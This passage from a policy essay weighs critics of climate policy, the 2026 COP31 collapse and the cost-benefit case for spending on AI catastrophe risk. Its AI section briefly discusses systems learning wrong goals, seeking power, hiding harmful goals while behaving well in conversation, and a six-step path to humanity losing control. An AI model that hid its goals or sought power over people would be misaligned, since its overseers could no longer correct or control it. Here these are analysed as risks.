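The argument would also excuse almost every polluter. Eighty sources the size of the American vehicle fleet would together warm the planet by about 3°C, though each would contribute only 0.037°C. The Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in 2007, after an earlier administration had declined to regulate vehicle emissions. It held that a small step can provide some relief, and observed that agencies usually "whittle away" at massive problems over time.

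Lomborg's version is more careful than the EPA's because he normally compares the small change in temperature with the cost of achieving it. This comparison is useful when politicians promise that one treaty will stop climate change. It is also reasonable to doubt whether a country should bear a heavy cost if others won't follow. But giving the benefit in hundredths of a degree and the cost in billions of dollars makes almost any climate policy look absurd, even one that pays for itself.

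### What have researchers found about the public?

The critics write mostly for ordinary voters, who may matter more than ministers in the long run. Researchers have studied the critics' messages much more thoroughly than the effects of those messages.

Travis Coan, Constantine Boussalis and colleagues (2021) trained a computer program to sort the claims in about 255,000 documents that conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs published between 1998 and 2020. Their categories ran from "global warming is not happening" to "climate solutions won't work". Think tanks wrote a great deal about policies and their costs, while blogs mostly attacked climate science and scientists. In an earlier study of more than 16,000 think-tank documents from 1998 to 2013, Boussalis and Coan found that arguments about science had grown relative to arguments about policy. It is therefore too simple, at least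 for those years, to say that contrarians steadily moved from disputing the science to arguing about costs.

There is better evidence of such a shift on YouTube. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used Coan's program on transcripts of about 12,000 videos from 96 channels. Claims that warming is harmless, that solutions will not work or that climate science and campaigners cannot be trusted rose from 35% of all contrarian claims in 2018 to 70% in 2023. The group called these claims "new denial". The label is unfair to some critics, because the program identifies the kind of claim but doesn't check whether it is false. A correct statement that a biofuel subsidy wastes money could fall into the same category as a lie about wind turbines. Google had stopped placing advertisements on videos that denied warming or its human cause, which gave their makers a financial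 reason to switch to other claims.

Other researchers have given names to these arguments. Paul Stern and colleagues described "neoskepticism" in *Science* in 2016 as the view that humans are changing the climate but that the risks are too small or uncertain to justify ambitious cuts. William Lamb and colleagues (2020) identified 12 "discourses of climate delay" in four groups:

- shifting responsibility to somebody else
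- favouring solutions that change little
- stressing the drawbacks of climate policy
- declaring that it is too late

Both articles help readers recognise certain arguments, but neither measured whether those arguments persuade anyone. Lamb and colleagues accept that some of them raise legitimate concerns. Lomborg's case for research before subsidies fits their second group, and it was partly right.

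Alexander Petersen and colleagues (2019) compared the coverage of 386 prominent contrarians and 386 prominent climate scientists in about 100,000 media articles. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles, but the two groups were about equally visible in a selection of mainstream outlets. Many of the contrarians denied the basic science, so these figures are weak evidence about media coverage of Lomborg and the lukewarmers.

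Experiments come closer to measuring persuasion. Tobia Spampatti and colleagues (2024) tested 6,816 people in 12 countries, some of whom read real messages attacking climate science and climate measures. The messages lowered belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations and warm feelings towards climate action by 0.33. The second drop would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 37th percentile. Readers also did less work on a task that helped the environment. Warning people in advance, or reminding them of the scientific consensus, gave almost no protection.

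The larger effect on feelings about climate action is the more relevant one here, because the cost-benefit critics are trying to change views on policy, not belief in warming. But Spampatti and colleagues used disinformation, and measured its effects soon after people had read it. A reader might respond differently to an economist's article, and might have forgotten it a month later. In a 2022 experiment by Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, accurate science articles made Americans' beliefs about climate change more accurate, but the improvement soon faded, and sceptical opinion pieces could also cancel it. If the effects of a sceptical article fade as quickly, the critics would have to keep repeating their arguments to change opinion, as Lomborg has done in newspaper columns for two decades.

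Surveys suggest that the futility argument could do particular harm. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Stefanie Stantcheva and colleagues questioned more than 40,000 people in 20 countries. Support for a climate policy depended heavily on whether people thought it would reduce emissions, whether it would hurt the poor and whether their own household would lose. Explaining how a policy worked and who would gain from it raised support, while describing the damage from climate change did much less. Lomborg's columns address effectiveness and cost, so they could plausibly lower support among readers they convince.

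Even if the critics did weaken support, the public has not turned against climate policy in general. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) reported that in a 2021–2022 survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, 89% wanted their government to do more about global warming and 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight it. People are less willing to pay an actual tax than they say in surveys, but these answers suggest that the public does not consider the problem trivial.

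### Prices, parties and lobbyists

Other causes, most simply higher energy prices, explain many of the setbacks to climate policy at least as well as the critics do. In late 2018 French drivers in yellow vests blocked roads to protest fuel taxes, and the government cancelled a planned increase. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre later surveyed about 3,000 French people on a carbon tax whose revenue the state would return equally to every adult, and only 10% approved. Most people would have gained money but thought they would lose it. Many also believed that the tax would not help the environment. Critics could have encouraged that belief, but people angry about taxes could easily have reached it on their own.

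In the United States, party politics has probably mattered more than the critics. Robert Brulle and colleagues (2012) combined 74 opinion surveys from 2002 to 2010 to track American concern about climate change. Concern rose and fell mainly with the signals politicians gave and the state of the economy. Extreme weather had no detectable effect, and new scientific information had only a small one. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2018) analysed about 8,000 American news stories and found that politicians, especially Democrats, appeared in them much more than organised sceptics did. Republican voters may therefore have turned against climate policy because Democrats supported it.

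Lobbying is the only rival cause whose effect on a particular law researchers have estimated. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) studied the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American emissions. The House approved it in 2009, but the Senate never passed it. They used share prices to work out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill, then compared this with what those companies spent on lobbying. They estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. No one has produced a comparable figure for Lomborg or the lukewarmers.

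Industry did not cause every setback, however. In *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission*, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program calls the 2026 repeal "largely unwanted by industry". Ford, the American Petroleum Institute and a trade association of electricity companies were among those who sent comments to the EPA. Kranz and colleagues report that many businesses worried about new state laws and about lawsuits that federal regulation had helped keep out of court. The repeal went further than much of industry wanted, so party politics is the most likely explanation.

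These causes overlap, which makes the critics' influence hard to isolate. A politician who opposes a carbon tax for party reasons may quote Lomborg to explain the decision, and a voter may then accept the argument because it comes from a trusted party. A study that attributes the voter's view to the party would miss Lomborg's contribution, while a study of his articles might attribute the party's influence to him. Most plausibly, the critics gave people who already opposed climate policy a better argument than denying the science. This would have helped the opposition last as outright denial became harder to defend, but would not have created it.

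### The failed summit of November 2026

A setback for climate policy can easily look like a victory for the critics, as the collapse of the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, shows. The talks ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without a main agreement, the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009. In *Lomborg jubler over klima-kollaps* (Hartung, 2026), published by the Danish tabloid B.T., which uses Lomborg as its climate expert, he called the collapse a fantastic thing for the world. He said that 31 summits had achieved nothing and that this was perhaps a more honest result.

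The European Union and its allies rejected the final COP31 text because they considered it too weak, according to Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun (2026) in *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal*. Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that a group of oil producers led by Saudi Arabia and including Russia had kept any mention of fossil fuels out of the text. These countries depend on oil sales, so they had reason to oppose such wording regardless of any cost-benefit analysis.

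Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, instead blame the EU for the pact's collapse. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. By their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a move away from fossil fuels, although groups containing more than 100 developing countries did not support its demand for a roadmap. Many of those countries were also unhappy about climate finance and the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports. Governments did adopt separate decisions on adaptation and finance, so the talks did not fail entirely.

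Some developing countries told the Turkish hosts that they did not want any signals that would hurt their economies. Lomborg said much the same to B.T., arguing that nobody can run a negotiation in which everyone must agree to something that harms them. This similarity isn't evidence that those governments had listened to him, because the US Senate had raised the same objection in 1997, a year before he published anything on the climate.

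## Do the same arguments hold against AI risk priorities?

The critics' arguments that precautions are costly and that the money could be better spent apply fairly well to warnings of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, though their strength depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. The arguments that past alarms proved false and that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms are weaker.

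Warnings about AI cover deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist using it to design a deadly virus, and the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

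### Do failed climate forecasts count against AI warnings?

*AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026), a "No sacred cows" column published in The Spectator Australia in May, makes the most direct comparison. The columnist was responding to a documentary about Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who warns that machines will come to see humans much as humans see chimpanzees. The columnist thinks such warnings fill a gap left by fading interest in the climate and appeal to educated people because the remedies create jobs for experts. The columnist cites Al Gore's prediction that summer ice would vanish from the Arctic by 2014 as evidence that these forecasters are unreliable, and adds that elites have panicked over every new technology since the printing press.

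The Arctic forecast did fail. In 2009 Gore spoke of a 75% chance that the ice would disappear in summer within five to seven years, and the scientist whose work he cited disowned the figure. But one politician's mistake is weak evidence about the climate, and weaker still about AI, where the forecasters and their reasons are different. The history of technology is also more mixed than the columnist suggests. In 1974, for example, two chemists correctly warned that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer.

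A record of false alarms does lower the odds that the next alarm is true. If something has never happened in *n* trials, a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that it happens in the next one at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten false alarms, the chance that the eleventh is true is one in 12, or about 8%. After 98 it is 1%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the rule treats all alarms as alike and they are not. The record also could not include a warning of human extinction that came true, since nobody would be left to record it. Even a long run of false alarms leaves a chance worth worrying about when the possible loss is everyone's life.

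The columnist also doubts that AI is capable enough to be dangerous, citing people in the industry who think large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will only ever be very good at tasks in particular domains. On this view, coders, lawyers and accountants should worry, but hardly anyone else. By late 2026 this looked wrong. A technology that threatens coders, lawyers and accountants is already fairly general. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) distrust many predictions about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), but they call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect it to keep improving quickly.

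AI systems have improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Nobody knows how long this gap will last, and a system could do a great deal of harm without being able to write a good research paper.

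The columnist also argues that AI companies will put safety first without regulation, because a rogue system would destroy their business. That incentive exists but is too small, because a company can lose no more than its own value, while a catastrophe would fall mostly on people who own no part of it. Jones calls these effects on outsiders "huge" and thinks the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. Nordhaus makes the same case for taxing carbon.

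In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the debate to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that this old dream still shapes discussion. An idea's origin in fiction is a reason to examine it carefully, but it cannot show that the idea is false.

Many warnings about AI start from the observation that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that agents will therefore pursue it regardless of the consequences. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the law. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has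 to show that AI systems would care so little about people that they would permanently disempower humanity to get what they want.

Researchers have shown that AI systems can learn the wrong goal. One system, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad answers that this was a very simple system and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave what Thorstad considers the correct moral reasons.

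That reply is weak evidence about how a system would act, because a model can answer well in conversation and still behave badly when it works on its own. Thorstad himself mentions that a system with harmful goals might have a reason to hide them. His argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, which does not require the system to have harmful goals. He claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI will seek catastrophic power. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the danger as proven, but it leaves open whether the chance is 5%, 0.1% or much smaller.

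### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The same columnist calls films about an AI apocalypse an unhelpful distraction from the threat that AI poses to civil rights. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in the essay *Big bang, low bar*, similarly urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. Present harms include biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

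Some critics claim that climate alarm crowds out concern for poverty. The AI version of this claim is that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone was the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable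 AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed these ratings compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment | Change | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | yes |
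| | Third | +0.25 | yes |
| AI's capability of immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | yes |
| | Third | +0.12 | no |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | no |
| | Third | +0.07 | no |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | borderline |
| | Third | +0.11 | no |

The last column corrects for the number of comparisons, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and, with that many tests, a few will look significant by chance. If frightening headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only one of the six ratings fell, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce that result. Participants in every group of that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

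The result is good evidence against a simple trade-off in people's minds, but the article's title is a little too strong. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage.

Public concern also differs from government priority. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as human-like, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented social and environmental harms.

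British spending suggests that the line between present and future AI harms is much less clear in budgets than in editorials. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), a government plan of October 2026 assigned £415 million to four security programmes, two-thirds of the £621 million it itemised for AI. The plan includes £70 million for a centre on software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national "cyber shield", both of which could protect people from ordinary criminals as well as from rogue machines. This makes it hard to tell whether fear of catastrophe is crowding out everything else, as a critic might argue.

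### When do precautions do more harm than good?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against drastic precautions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable. They argue that AI methods may improve quickly, but companies take much longer to build useful products from them, and people and organisations take longer still to change how they work. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with humans remaining in control.

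If they are right, AI's main harms would resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. Measures designed to contain an uncontrollable superintelligence would then make things much worse, because rules that kept powerful systems in a few hands could deepen those harms. The Spectator columnist similarly argues that regulation favours big companies, which can afford compliance departments, over start-ups. Ridley makes the same kind of objection to biofuels, a precaution that itself did harm by destroying forests.

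Precautions that slow AI would also delay its benefits, which Jones says could include nearly free clean energy and cures for cancer. In earlier work he asked how much risk people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year but brought a one-time chance of killing everyone. He found that if AI also lowered ordinary death rates, fairly large risks could be worth taking. Advocates of slowing AI should therefore count the people who would die during a delay from diseases that AI might have cured.

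Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they call the median outcome but do not put probabilities on the others, which weakens their argument. Lomborg has the same problem when he chooses a temperature target from a central estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict limits on AI would cost 2% of world income and would prevent a loss of 50% if AI turned out to be dangerous. The limits would be worth having if the chance of danger were above 4%, even before allowing for people's aversion to large losses. Two people who agree that AI will probably be normal should therefore reach opposite conclusions about the limits if one puts the chance of danger at 1% and the other at 10%.

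To guard against catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a main goal and to rely on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In *The missing quadrant*, written with Rishi Bommasani, they call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. They treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as only one of a broad set of defences. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to making it the main defence.

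Resilience resembles adaptation to climate change, which the Copenhagen panels also preferred to steep emission cuts. Much of it would be useful even without an AI catastrophe. Better detection of new diseases would help against natural epidemics, and more secure software would help against criminals, so a government could fund such measures without deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is.

Like adaptation, resilience works best while the damage is limited. A city can recover from a cyberattack, but only if its institutions still function and people still control them. Resilience may do little against a system that can outwit everyone trying to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is incoherent. Their conclusion depends more on their confidence in this claim than on any argument about costs and benefits.

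In 2025 they rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff and saw no need to plan for them, but in 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and planned regular tests that could give early warning of it. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but testing the alternative is a sensible response to uncertainty.

### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

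Charitable spending on AI safety is tiny compared with climate spending. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable funding platform Manifund, lists the main donors, whose grants add up to about $0.57 billion in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because some grants appear twice and the largest entry, $1 billion from the foundation Coefficient Giving, covers all catastrophic risks. They also leave out spending by AI companies and most governments.

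By contrast, the research group Climate Policy Initiative (2026) estimates that the world put $2.1 trillion into climate projects in 2025, over 1,000 times even the 2026 figure for AI safety. But most of the climate money is investment. Its *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (2026) reports that about 85% of the 2024 total went through domestic markets, and that private investors and households at home supplied 60% of the money for mitigation. A family that buys solar panels gets electricity in return, whereas a donor who funds AI safety research gets no income from the grant. A fairer comparison is the $136.7 billion of climate finance for developing countries in 2024, which is more than 70 times the AI safety figure, though it is mostly loans.

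Lomborg's opportunity-cost argument therefore fits AI safety better than it fits the climate. Whatever effect climate finance has had on other aid, nobody can redirect a family's spending on solar panels to bednets, but a foundation can move a grant from AI to malaria with one decision. AI is only one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports. Thorstad concludes that doubts about AI catastrophe make work on poverty, health and the climate relatively more attractive. On this argument, climate policy is one of the better uses of the money, whereas Lomborg ranks it below other causes.

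The two causes do not always compete. In October 2026 Coefficient said that by default it would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its funding of AI policy free of financial interest. The charity says on its website that the total will likely be hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the shares could be worth much less.

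The $1.85 billion would prevent about 370,000 deaths if it were spent on bednets, assuming they prevent one death for every $5,000, roughly what charity evaluators have estimated. To save as many lives on average, the AI grants would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8.2 billion people by about 0.0045 percentage points, or one in 22,000.

If the chance of such a catastrophe is 1%, the grants need to remove less than half a per cent of the danger to match the bednets. If the chance is one in 100,000, even removing all of the danger would not be enough. Donors also know much more about the effects of bednets, because researchers have tested them in randomised trials, whereas nobody can observe how much a grant has reduced the chance of something that has never happened.

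### A cost-benefit calculation for AI

Jones approaches the question as an economist would approach road safety. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Removing a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average annual output per American of about $85,000. No policy is likely to remove the whole risk. The value of removing a tenth of it is

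$10 million × 1% × 1/10 = $10,000 per person

The answer falls in step with the assumed probability and with how well the spending works.

| Chance of death without action | Removing a tenth of it | Removing a hundredth | Removing a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| 0.01% | $100 | $10 | $1 |

The grants expected in 2026 come to a little over $5 for each American. Even if only American lives counted, the grants would be worth their cost if the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% and the money removed a thousandth of that risk. They would not be worth it if the chance were 0.01% and the money still removed only a thousandth of the risk.

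Jones then calculates how much a country should spend. His model has a single danger that strikes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. He counts only people alive today. The table shows how changing one assumption changes the best level of annual spending.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of national income |
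|---|---|
| 1% risk, as above | 15.8% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% |
| 0.1% risk | nothing |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |

The recommended spending would also fall to zero if it were one-fifth as effective as in the main case. Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. In 33% of them the country should spend nothing, and the average recommended spending across all of them was 8.1% of national income. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, though he accepts that nobody has shown this was the right amount.

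The recommended shares look much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Only half of the 1% risk is removable, so cutting the total risk by a tenth means removing a fifth of that half. By his formula, this would take about a third of a year's income, or $27,000 a person, for a benefit worth only $10,000. The shares seem to come out so large because the model counts ten years of spending towards lowering the risk but only about one year of lost consumption as a cost.

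At a 5% risk, the lower of the two survey medians, the same proportional reduction would be worth $50,000 and would pass the test. It could also pass at 1% if the first safety measures were much cheaper than later ones, as the first emission cuts are. Jones's calculation therefore supports spending much more than a few dollars a person more strongly than it supports spending a tenth of national income. His finding that the right amount to spend can drop to zero holds either way. To argue for zero, sceptics need to show that the risk is very small or that money cannot reduce it.

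Jones's basic approach does not depend on special concern for the distant future. Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. It contrasts this with an argument from longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. That argument would justify protecting humanity even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which no democratic government could accept.

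Thorstad's mathematical objections target the longtermist argument. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he contends that common estimates of the value of preventing extinction are far too high. One mistake is to confuse the risk in a single period with the risk over all time. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point does not cut the risk over the next million centuries by one point, because humanity would have to survive the later centuries too.

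A second mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger that remains from other causes and later periods. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to five. One extra century is an enormous benefit, but it is far less than a million centuries. On these assumptions, surviving the present gains us less if the future is more dangerous.

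Thorstad's third objection is that estimates of astronomical value rely on immense numbers of future people, but populations may level off or shrink. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), a reply by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives 10^52 future people as an example of these numbers.

Longtermists can answer that the danger may be temporary. Even a 1% chance that humanity survives this century and then a million more would add thousands of centuries to its expected survival time. But a tiny probability of an immense future then dominates the calculation, much as the worst outcomes do in Weitzman's dismal theorem, and nobody can check that probability.

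None of this much weakens the calculation that counts only people alive today. A person who accepts all three of Thorstad's objections can still think it worth $10,000 to cut a 1% chance of death by a tenth. His doubts about power-seeking are more relevant there, because they bear on whether the chance is anywhere near 1%. Martin and Pindyck (2015) also showed that a society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe whose prevention passes a cost-benefit test on its own, so spending on AI must compete with protection against other disasters.

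### Where the two cases differ

Discounting matters far less for AI risk than for climate change, because many warnings about AI concern the next ten years. Much of the dispute over the 2004 Copenhagen ranking was about harm a century or more away.

| $100 of harm occurring in | Worth today at 1.5% | Worth today at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $86 | $61 |
| 100 years | $23 | 76 cents |

Using Cline's discount rate instead of the panel's multiplies the value of preventing harm a century from now by thirty, but the value of preventing harm ten years from now by only 1.4. A critic therefore cannot use the discount rate to dismiss near-term AI risk, as the panel could with the worst climate outcomes. That argument would still apply to a catastrophe that is possible only a century from now.

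Evidence is a much bigger difference, and it can support either side of the argument. Lewis and Sherwood disagree about whether doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 2 or 3°C, but they agree on what they are estimating, and they can test their answers against thermometer readings, satellite data and evidence from the last ice age. AI has no counterpart to the temperature record, and no measured quantity that links more capable systems to a given amount of harm. The survey of AI researchers recorded opinions, and a change in wording moved the median from 5% to 10%.

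Forecasters have to build their estimates from a chain of judgements instead. Thorstad sets out a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six steps:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
- People have strong incentives to build them.
- Systems with the right goals prove much harder to build than flawed ones that look attractive to use.
- Some of the flawed systems seek power over people.
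- The problem grows until humanity has lost control entirely.
- This loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

The overall probability is the product of the six steps' probabilities, each judged assuming the earlier steps have happened. If every step has an 80% chance, the result is 26%. At 50% each it is 1.6%, and at 30% each it is 0.07%. Reasonable people could hold any of these estimates, but the first would justify a very large effort and the last perhaps only a modest one. The calculation also leaves out misuse and other routes to disaster.

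This should make people on both sides less confident. Someone who claims that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity has no record of past cases and no established theory to support that estimate. The Spectator columnist who calls such fears "sci-fi fantasies" has no better evidence that the chance is negligible. Tests such as those by Kapoor and colleagues can show what AI systems can do, which helps with the early steps of the chain. They reveal much less about whether a system would seek power or whether people could stop it.

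Governments may also have less time to learn about AI risks than about climate change. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, so they can watch the temperature and tighten their policies, though delay makes the eventual warming worse. AI systems can change substantially within a year. A government can repeal a rule that turns out to be too strict, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its files are public. This favours precautions that are easy to reverse, such as testing and monitoring, over both long bans and waiting for proof. A country that cuts its emissions reduces the harm from climate change in proportion, which answers the argument that acting alone is futile. But a country that slows AI alone may gain little if another builds the dangerous system anyway.
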